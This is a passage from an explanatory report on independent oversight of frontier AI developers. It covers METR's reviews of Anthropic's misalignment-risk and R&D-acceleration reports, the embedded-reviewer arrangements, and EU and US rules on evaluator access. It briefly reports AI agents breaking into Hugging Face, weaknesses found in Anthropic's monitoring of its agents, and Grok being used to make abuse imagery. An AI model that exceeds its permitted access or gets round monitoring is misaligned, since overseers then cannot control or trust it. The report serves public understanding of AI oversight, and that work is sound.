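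Time matters as much as access. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated on site. They had two days at first and six in the end. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Transluce has six weeks at OpenAI, but it too expects "a large number of transcripts".

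### METR's October review: probably low risk, poor evidence

METR published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October, five days after the announcement of embedded access, so most of the work must have relied on earlier access. METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year, starting with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

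Anthropic had argued in a report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

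The two companies' readers need to know which of these reasons supports a verdict of low risk. Effective training and monitoring may also keep a more capable successor safe, but a model's lack of skill to do serious damage gives no reassurance about a later model that has that skill.

After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In a separate exercise, a METR employee had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's list of its publications.

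METR had reached a similarly split verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR found too small and too coarse to reveal much, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the claim if it had only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because its own tests, and the absence of public reports of the model automating any key field, supported the claim.

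METR's agreement in these cases is worth more than a company's unchecked claim because METR also used other evidence, but it does not mean the company had proved its case. Someone who read only that an independent reviewer "agrees with Anthropic" would miss most of both reviews.

### How fast Anthropic's research is speeding up

The second autumn report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November. It did not come from the six embedded reviewers either. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the work had begun well before the embedded reviewer programme and was separate from it.

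The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the review from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on the computing power used in training, data on staffing and AI use, and internal analyses, but withheld a small number of items it considered too sensitive. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains that METR worked from these records and did not ask to use the unreleased models itself.

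Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

#### The benchmark index

The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025:

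acceleration = yearly gain in the index after October 2025 ÷ yearly gain before

METR's result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. Anthropic had reported 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, so an outsider who tracked only public launches would have underestimated the change.

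The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR made other reasonable choices, such as a different assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from every developer included, it was 1.4. METR thought that gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would inflate the later jump, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

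According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR listed further reasons for doubt. The index measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate could also prove too low if AI takes over more research tasks.

#### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but stressed that this estimate was very uncertain. If the pace doubled and 80% of the increase came from AI, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as the biggest factor.

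Staff reported much larger effects. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

The figure of 12 could be accurate and still be compatible with METR's estimate. If AI makes people 12 times faster at 55% of the work on a new model, and the rest, such as waiting for a training run, takes as long as before, the total time falls to 0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12, or about half. The company would then develop the model only about twice as fast.

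METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and was not confident. If capabilities keep growing at this pace, the main reason METR gave in October for thinking the risk was low will not hold for long.

#### Two versions of the August report

METR also compared Anthropic's public and private accounts of acceleration in August. Publicly, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator from the private figures.

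Although 1.97 is strictly below two, the public wording hid how close Anthropic was, and METR judged that the wording understated the acceleration overall. METR could find this because it had both documents, whereas no test of a released model would have revealed it.

### What Anthropic removed, and why

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. The terms of this assessment allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic also removed the detailed list of data METR had seen, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR kept its main conclusions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

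McCandlish defended the decision in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check. But he argued that the exact causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

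The argument is serious because a list of the techniques that worked best would help any rival, but it is weaker for evidence that shows only how large the effect was. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it commercial reasons to control what was published.

The redactions also affect a current dispute over the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the assessment as showing that the company had probably already crossed it. On 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. Outsiders cannot judge whether current models already met the threshold, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

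Anthropic's terms for the six embedded reviewers are tighter, since they allow redactions only in predefined categories. The November report might not have been much fuller under these terms, because Anthropic lists compute and training information as commercially sensitive, and most of the missing evidence probably concerns those subjects. METR's right to call a redaction unjustified may be more useful than the limit on categories.

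A regulator could read the full text without any rival seeing it, as the European Commission does with the yearly audits of large platforms. Mowshowitz relays the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. Sending Transluce's complete findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is only a partial substitute, because the committee belongs to the organisation under review.

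### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4, for how much confidence an audit of a frontier AI company can justify. They define an audit as outsiders using deep, secure access to non-public information to verify the company's claims about safety and security and to judge its practices against relevant standards.

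| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit of particular systems, with some non-public information and considerable trust in what the company supplies |
| AAL-2 | A broader audit that also examines the company's practices, with more internal evidence and access to staff |
| AAL-3 | Deeper and longer access, with enough independent checking to make serious deception by the company unlikely to succeed |
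| AAL-4 | Continuous verification that would hold up even against a company determined to deceive its auditors |

Brundage and colleagues treat the first level as roughly the best existing practice and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The upper two levels need methods and institutions that do not exist yet.

Transluce's pilot fits AAL-1, since it covers selected tests for six weeks and OpenAI chooses much of the material. Apollo's access goes further, because it lasts four months and includes training data and records of internal use. METR's work inside Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2, because the reviewers can follow a question through internal tools and talk to staff across the company. For its November assessment, METR had unusually detailed data on one question, but Anthropic supplied it and METR could not run the newest models to check the scores.

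None of the arrangements approaches AAL-3. METR can compare what different Anthropic employees tell it and look for documents that contradict them, which makes a lie harder to maintain, but Anthropic controls the systems that store those documents. To reach AAL-3, reviewers would need ways to confirm, for instance, that their list of training runs was complete, perhaps by comparing it with records of computing use that the research teams could not edit.

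### How independent the reviewers are

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their reviewers, and OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends. Screening for security is reasonable, but a company could use the same power to keep out a critic. Transluce has said the screening covers security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, but has not said whether it will report a rejection.

Reviewers here face less financial pressure than in most audits. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no fees, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Accenture, whose AI business Faculty is also becoming an evaluator for Anthropic, is less independent. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that Accenture and Anthropic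 have each committed at least $1 billion to develop new safeguards. Anthropic's own criteria rule out evaluators that hold its equity or depend on it financially, and a joint venture of that size is hard to reconcile with the rule against financial dependence.

Like the testers of unreleased models, METR still needs the companies' goodwill to get access. It reviews both Anthropic and OpenAI. Few other organisations have the skills, so the same blind spot can affect reviews of several companies. But a company that dropped METR after a critical report would attract attention and struggle to find a replacement with the same standing.

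People also move between the companies and the organisations that check them. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI, as did Brundage. This experience helps reviewers know which records exist and which explanations are implausible, but it may also leave them with friends at the company or hopes of a job there. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

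Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside large banks, though it accepts that the parallel is imperfect. Several of the objections also apply to bank examiners, who rely heavily on the bank's own records, often come from the industry or later join it, and keep most of their findings confidential. Financial auditors are paid by the company they examine, and four firms audit most large listed companies. METR compares well with both groups, since it takes no fee and publishes its conclusions.

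The small number of reviewers weakens the comparison with bank examiners. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established process, while the six people at Anthropic will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He still thinks having the six is better than having none. Their findings may be sound where they had time to look, but a lack of findings elsewhere would be little evidence that nothing is wrong.

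The greater difference is power. A bank cannot refuse or dismiss its examiners, and regulators can order it to change what it does. US law also bars a large bank's senior examiners from working for that bank for a year after they leave the regulator. Financial auditors follow common standards, and a listed company that loses its auditor must explain this publicly and find another. If METR publishes an assessment that Anthropic's evidence is inadequate, as it did in May and October, Anthropic can still train and release its next model.

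## ChatGPT and the law: what outsiders may demand of AI developers

The reviewers inside Anthropic and OpenAI depend on agreements that either company can let lapse, but EU law now also makes demands that AI developers cannot decline. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), making it the first generative AI service subject to the law's strictest duties. OpenAI had reported an average of 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, against a threshold of 45 million. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives a later count of 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September. The duties apply from January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

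### Why a chatbot counts as a search engine

The DSA defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search, in principle, all websites by entering queries, and that returns results "in any format". Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the Commission's reasoning that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that meets this definition because it responds to prompts "including by searching the web". On this reading, a search engine does not have to return a list of links. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) adds that a recital of the EU's AI Act foresees chatbots that search the web and combine the results into one answer. Some sites block ChatGPT's search, but Google does not index every page either.

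The "intermediary" requirement is harder to meet. An intermediary passes on or stores other people's information and remains broadly neutral towards it. Marco Bassini of Tilburg University points out in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* that a chatbot seems to create most of its output itself, which makes its provider more like an editor. Before the designation, a critic named Barata argued in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA* that regulators should distinguish tools that only assist a search from tools that deliver elaborate answers, even if those answers started from a search.

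The Commission could have called ChatGPT a platform instead. Stan (2026) explains in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that this label would have implied that a model's words are someone else's content, because platforms host what users upload and are generally not liable for it. Lorente and Gardhouse wanted both labels, because paying users can publish their own versions of ChatGPT ("custom GPTs") for others to find and use.

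If OpenAI challenged the designation, user numbers would be a poor ground, since its own count was three and a half times the threshold. In October 2026, in a case brought by the owner of Stripchat, the General Court also accepted that the Commission may reject a company's adjustments to its user count if it gives sufficient reasons, according to Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026). The definition of a search engine looks like a better ground. As of February 2026, no court had interpreted it for generative AI, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026).

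### Chats without a web search

ChatGPT automatically searches the web for some queries, and Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate of 46%. Its other answers come from what the model learned in training, and whether the DSA applies to them is unsettled. In Stan's example, a request to name the candidates in a local election should fall under the law, while a conversation about whom to vote for may not. A 14-year-old who asks ChatGPT about self-harm could likewise get an answer that involved no search.

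Lorente and Gardhouse think the DSA's rules for search engines should cover all of ChatGPT's answers, including those it gives without a search. They argue that a model trained on much of the internet serves the same purpose as a search engine, and that excluding it because it has no conventional index would put form over substance. But the DSA counts people as users of a search engine if they see information it has "indexed", and Lorente and Gardhouse concede that this wording may be a problem for answers given without a search.

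A less ambitious argument relies on Article 34, which requires companies to assess the risks of their service "and its related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think there is a case that the chat function is such a system. They also mention a precedent against this reading, in which the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging.

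The first real test may be Grok, the chatbot built into X. Users had it undress people in photographs, including children, and at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse spread on the platform. X had published three yearly risk reports without assessing Grok. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) studies how the two services fit together and concludes that Grok is either part of X or a related system, and that X should have assessed it. The Commission opened an investigation in January 2026. Its decision could define "related system" for ChatGPT too.

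Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission has so far said only that it can examine the functions behind ChatGPT and its related systems "where applicable". If the Commission applies the law only to conversations in which ChatGPT searches the web, OpenAI's own software will determine which conversations are covered. OpenAI could then reduce the law's reach by making ChatGPT search less often, even if people kept asking the same questions.

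### A request about news sources

From January 2027 researchers can use both parts of Article 40 to request data from OpenAI. The right to public data will probably yield little, because conversations are private. Custom GPTs in the public directory should count as public data, but it is unclear whether ChatGPT's answers to a researcher's own queries do. Most of the useful evidence is internal, and to get it researchers need approval from the Irish coordinator under Article 40(4). That procedure had produced no approvals by September 2026.

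A research team might want to know whether ChatGPT favours some news publishers when people in the EU ask about current affairs. The DSA lists media pluralism among the fundamental rights at risk, and Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI's assessment should cover how its citations affect publishers' visibility. AlgorithmWatch's pending request about Google's AI Overviews raises a similar concern. OpenAI says that ChatGPT search draws on outside search providers and on content that partners supply directly, so the team would need data on each step from a user's question to their click on a source.

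| Step | Data to request | What they would show |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT decides whether to search | Share of news questions that trigger a search, by country and language | How often it answers from memory |
| It sends queries to search providers and partners | The queries it wrote and the pages it got back, in order | Which publishers it could have used |
| It writes an answer | The pages it read and cited, and any rules that favour or exclude a source | Whether the choice favours some publishers |
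| The user reads the answer | Clicks on each cited link | Whether publishers gain visitors |

The second row matters most, because outsiders who send test questions can see the citations but not the pages ChatGPT passed over. If it cites a partner newspaper and a rival 1,000 times each, the citation counts are equal. But if the logs show that the partner's articles came up 2,000 times and the rival's 4,000 times, ChatGPT cited the partner in 50% of cases and the rival in 25%.

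That gap would still not prove favouritism. The partner's articles might answer the questions better, or a paywall might limit ChatGPT to the first paragraph of the rival's. An experiment in which OpenAI hid from the system which sources were partners would help to distinguish favouritism from these explanations. Researchers may request the results of such experiments, but if OpenAI has never run one, the right of access probably does not let them require the company to do so.

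#### The privacy of conversations

People tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their neighbours. The team could avoid most of this private information by requesting only the queries that ChatGPT wrote, with the country, week and sources, and not the conversations, although some queries would still contain names.

The Commission faced the same difficulty with the anonymised search data that Google must share with competitors. Recipients may not try to identify users or link the data with other datasets, and auditors check compliance. European Law Blog's *Overlapping GDPR and DMA Competences to Assess Anonymisation* notes that the duty to anonymise protects the person who searches but not a person named in the query, whose details may remain personal data. It adds that a national data protection authority could disagree with the Commission that the searchers are anonymous.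 Researchers working in a secure environment would pose less risk than a competitor holding a copy of the data.

OpenAI might propose removing rare queries, which are the easiest to trace to a person. That would remove much of the local news from a study of media pluralism and could distort the result, as happened when Facebook's link dataset left out links with fewer than 100 shares.

#### Likely objections

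OpenAI could argue that the designation does not cover questions answered without a search, which would remove the first row of the table. It could also say that it does not know how its search providers rank pages. That would be a valid ground for changing the request, but OpenAI must at some point receive the lists those providers return. Some records will also be missing, because OpenAI deletes temporary chats after 30 days, according to Lorente and Gardhouse.

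OpenAI's trade secrets objection would concern its rules for choosing sources. A secure server would address much of this objection, but OpenAI might still go to court. Google has appealed against an order to share its search data and asked for interim relief, according to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026). Google has a stronger commercial complaint than OpenAI would, because Google's data go to rival search engines, while OpenAI's would go to a team of academics who must publish their findings.

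### The AI Act: inspection by the Commission

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models, whatever product they run in. All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address systemic risks. The term covers cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, large-scale manipulation, threats to fundamental rights, and incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A harmful chat with a teenager could fall outside both laws, since it may involve no web search and is unlike the catastrophes that dominate this list.

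The Commission has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. The office starts by requesting documents and information. If these are insufficient to judge compliance, it may evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows evaluations to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts. A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can restrict its model's access to the EU market.

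*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) describes what the European Commission may demand for an evaluation, including source code, weights, the hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission's access may match or exceed that of the provider's own employees. It can make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the inspectors are testing. If the matter is urgent and there is initial evidence of a breach, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

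On paper, this is more access than METR has at Anthropic, where it normally cannot examine model architecture. It also addresses a weakness of voluntary testing, because a developer cannot tune its model to prompts it cannot see.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work, from an open call, a standing list or the scientific panel. In judging their independence, it must consider shared staff, ownership or resources, and any contracts with this or another provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such ties do not automatically exclude an expert. But the organisations with the most experience testing frontier models have recent agreements with the developers. A strict reading would therefore rule out METR or Apollo Research, while a loose one would give providers an argument against the appointment. Providers may submit objections to an expert but have no veto.

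Staffing is another limit. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026), and the AI Office was adding 38 staff to monitor companies (AP, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, 2026).

The office sent its first formal requests in late August. In one set, it asked providers about safety, security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission did not name the recipients.

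Outsiders can start this process, but they do not gain access to the model or the evidence. Anyone may complain to the AI Office, companies that build on a model have their own complaint channel, and people who work with a provider can report breaches confidentially, as Gao (2026) describes in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The regulation's chapter on evaluations does not require the Commission to publish what its experts find.

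### What the Code of Practice promises evaluators

Companies can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter comes closest to giving outside testers a place in European AI law. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must still meet the Act's duties by other means. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, Elon Musk's company signed only the safety chapter, and Meta has refused, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

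Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their most advanced models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. A company may skip the independent evaluation if the model is about as safe, on the risk in question, as one it has already assessed as acceptable. It may also skip it if it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

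The first exception could exempt many models from the rule, because developers often release models in small steps and make the comparison themselves. The second depends on what "qualified" means. The Code calls for expertise in the field and adequate security, and few organisations have both.

Signatories promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access after release to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Each signatory chooses the evaluators and publishes its selection criteria. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too.

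These evaluators also get a safe harbour. The company may not sue them, close their accounts or otherwise retaliate for their tests or for publishing the results, provided that they

- do not deliberately disrupt the service;
- do not deliberately misuse confidential user data;
- do not use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public;
- do not use their findings as a threat;
- follow the company's published rules for disclosing vulnerabilities.

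Those rules may delay publication by at most 30 business days, with exceptions such as when disclosure would materially increase the risk. The company may not train its models on the tests without permission. These terms are more generous than the approval clause in OpenAI's contract excerpts, but they protect only evaluators the company has admitted. The Code names no authority to which a rejected applicant could appeal.

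It is hard for outsiders to tell how well the promises work. The AI Office's August questions on external evaluations suggest that it is checking. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident from a company blog post.

### California and New York: disclosure without inspection

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and each report must summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved. A company that used no third-party evaluators can comply by saying so in the report. Companies may redact trade secrets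 and security details if they describe the type of redaction and give a reason.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Amendments agreed at the signing brought it close to California's law. It adds an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and requires companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents.

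Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires an audit, although lawmakers in both states considered one. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A draft of SB 53 postponed the same duty to 2030, and legislators removed it before the final vote. An early version of the RAISE Act also required a yearly audit. Under the laws as passed, readers can see whether a company claims to have used outside testers, but they cannot check how long the testers had or whether the company chose the friendliest ones unless it volunteers this.

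### Who may look, and what they can do about it

| Law | Who may look | At what | For which purpose | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 40(4) | Vetted researchers | Internal data of very large services, including ChatGPT from January 2027 | Research on systemic risks in the EU | The coordinator's request binds the company; fines up to 6% of turnover |
| DSA, Article 40(12) | Qualified researchers, including at non-profits | Public data | The same | Lawsuit, as in Germany; the same fines |
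| DSA, Article 37 | An auditor the company hires | All relevant data and premises | Yearly check of DSA duties | The company must answer the recommendations in public |
| AI Act | The Commission and its appointed experts | Models, including code and weights | Compliance and systemic risks | Corrective orders, market restrictions, fines up to 3% or €15 million |
| Code of Practice | Evaluators the company selects | Models before and after release | Tests for systemic risks | None for evaluators directly; the AI Office can follow up |
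| SB 53 | The public, through company reports | Summaries of risk assessments | Transparency on catastrophic risks | State lawsuit, up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | The public, through company reports | Similar summaries | The same | State lawsuit, up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |

No outsider has a legal right both to choose the question and to access the model. Those who may choose their own question can demand records of a service but not access to the model behind it, and those with a right to access the model must work for the Commission.

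### Should researchers have a right to study frontier models?

A platform-style right would let an independent authority approve a researcher's question and require the developer to provide what the research needs. The main argument for it is that developers otherwise choose who tests their models. A company can favour evaluators who look for bioweapons knowledge, which its own policy already covers, over those who study how a model talks to depressed teenagers or answers in Romanian. The few organisations that test frontier models cannot cover every such subject.

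Supporters can add that regulators' findings may stay confidential, whereas researchers would publish theirs. A second team could also repeat the work, which rarely happens when each evaluator has a private contract.

Opponents of a right to study models have a good practical objection. A platform's logs already exist, so the company can hand over a copy, but evidence about a model often does not exist until someone runs it thousands of times, possibly after further training. Such a right would therefore require computing power and engineers' time as well as data, and the authority would have to ration access.

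An Article 40(4) request would also be slow. It could take nearly eight months even if everyone met the deadlines, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. The delay is a serious problem for anyone who wants to influence a release, but it matters less for studies of how a product affects its users over a year.

Security concerns are strongest for access to weights and other internals, where one careless university could do lasting damage. A protected research account adds much less risk when millions of people already use the released model.

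Cost is a weaker objection. Verfassungsblog cites estimates that the DSA costs a single large platform from $150 million to €260 million a year, but these cover every duty in the law. Limiting the right to the largest developers would also spare new entrants. Companies might answer that the AI Act and the DSA already overlap, and that a third set of demands would take the same safety staff away from their work.

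These objections apply to different kinds of access, so a lawmaker could require some kinds without requiring all of them. For released models, there is a strong case for giving outsiders protected accounts, the version history needed to repeat a test, and records of real use, on terms set by someone other than the developer. The Code already promises part of this to evaluators whom companies choose, so the main change would be to have a regulator choose them. For weights and unreleased models, it is safer to give access to experts appointed by the Commission. The AI Office could partly make up for other outsiders' lack of direct access by publishing the experts' conclusions with the dangerous and commercially sensitive details removed.
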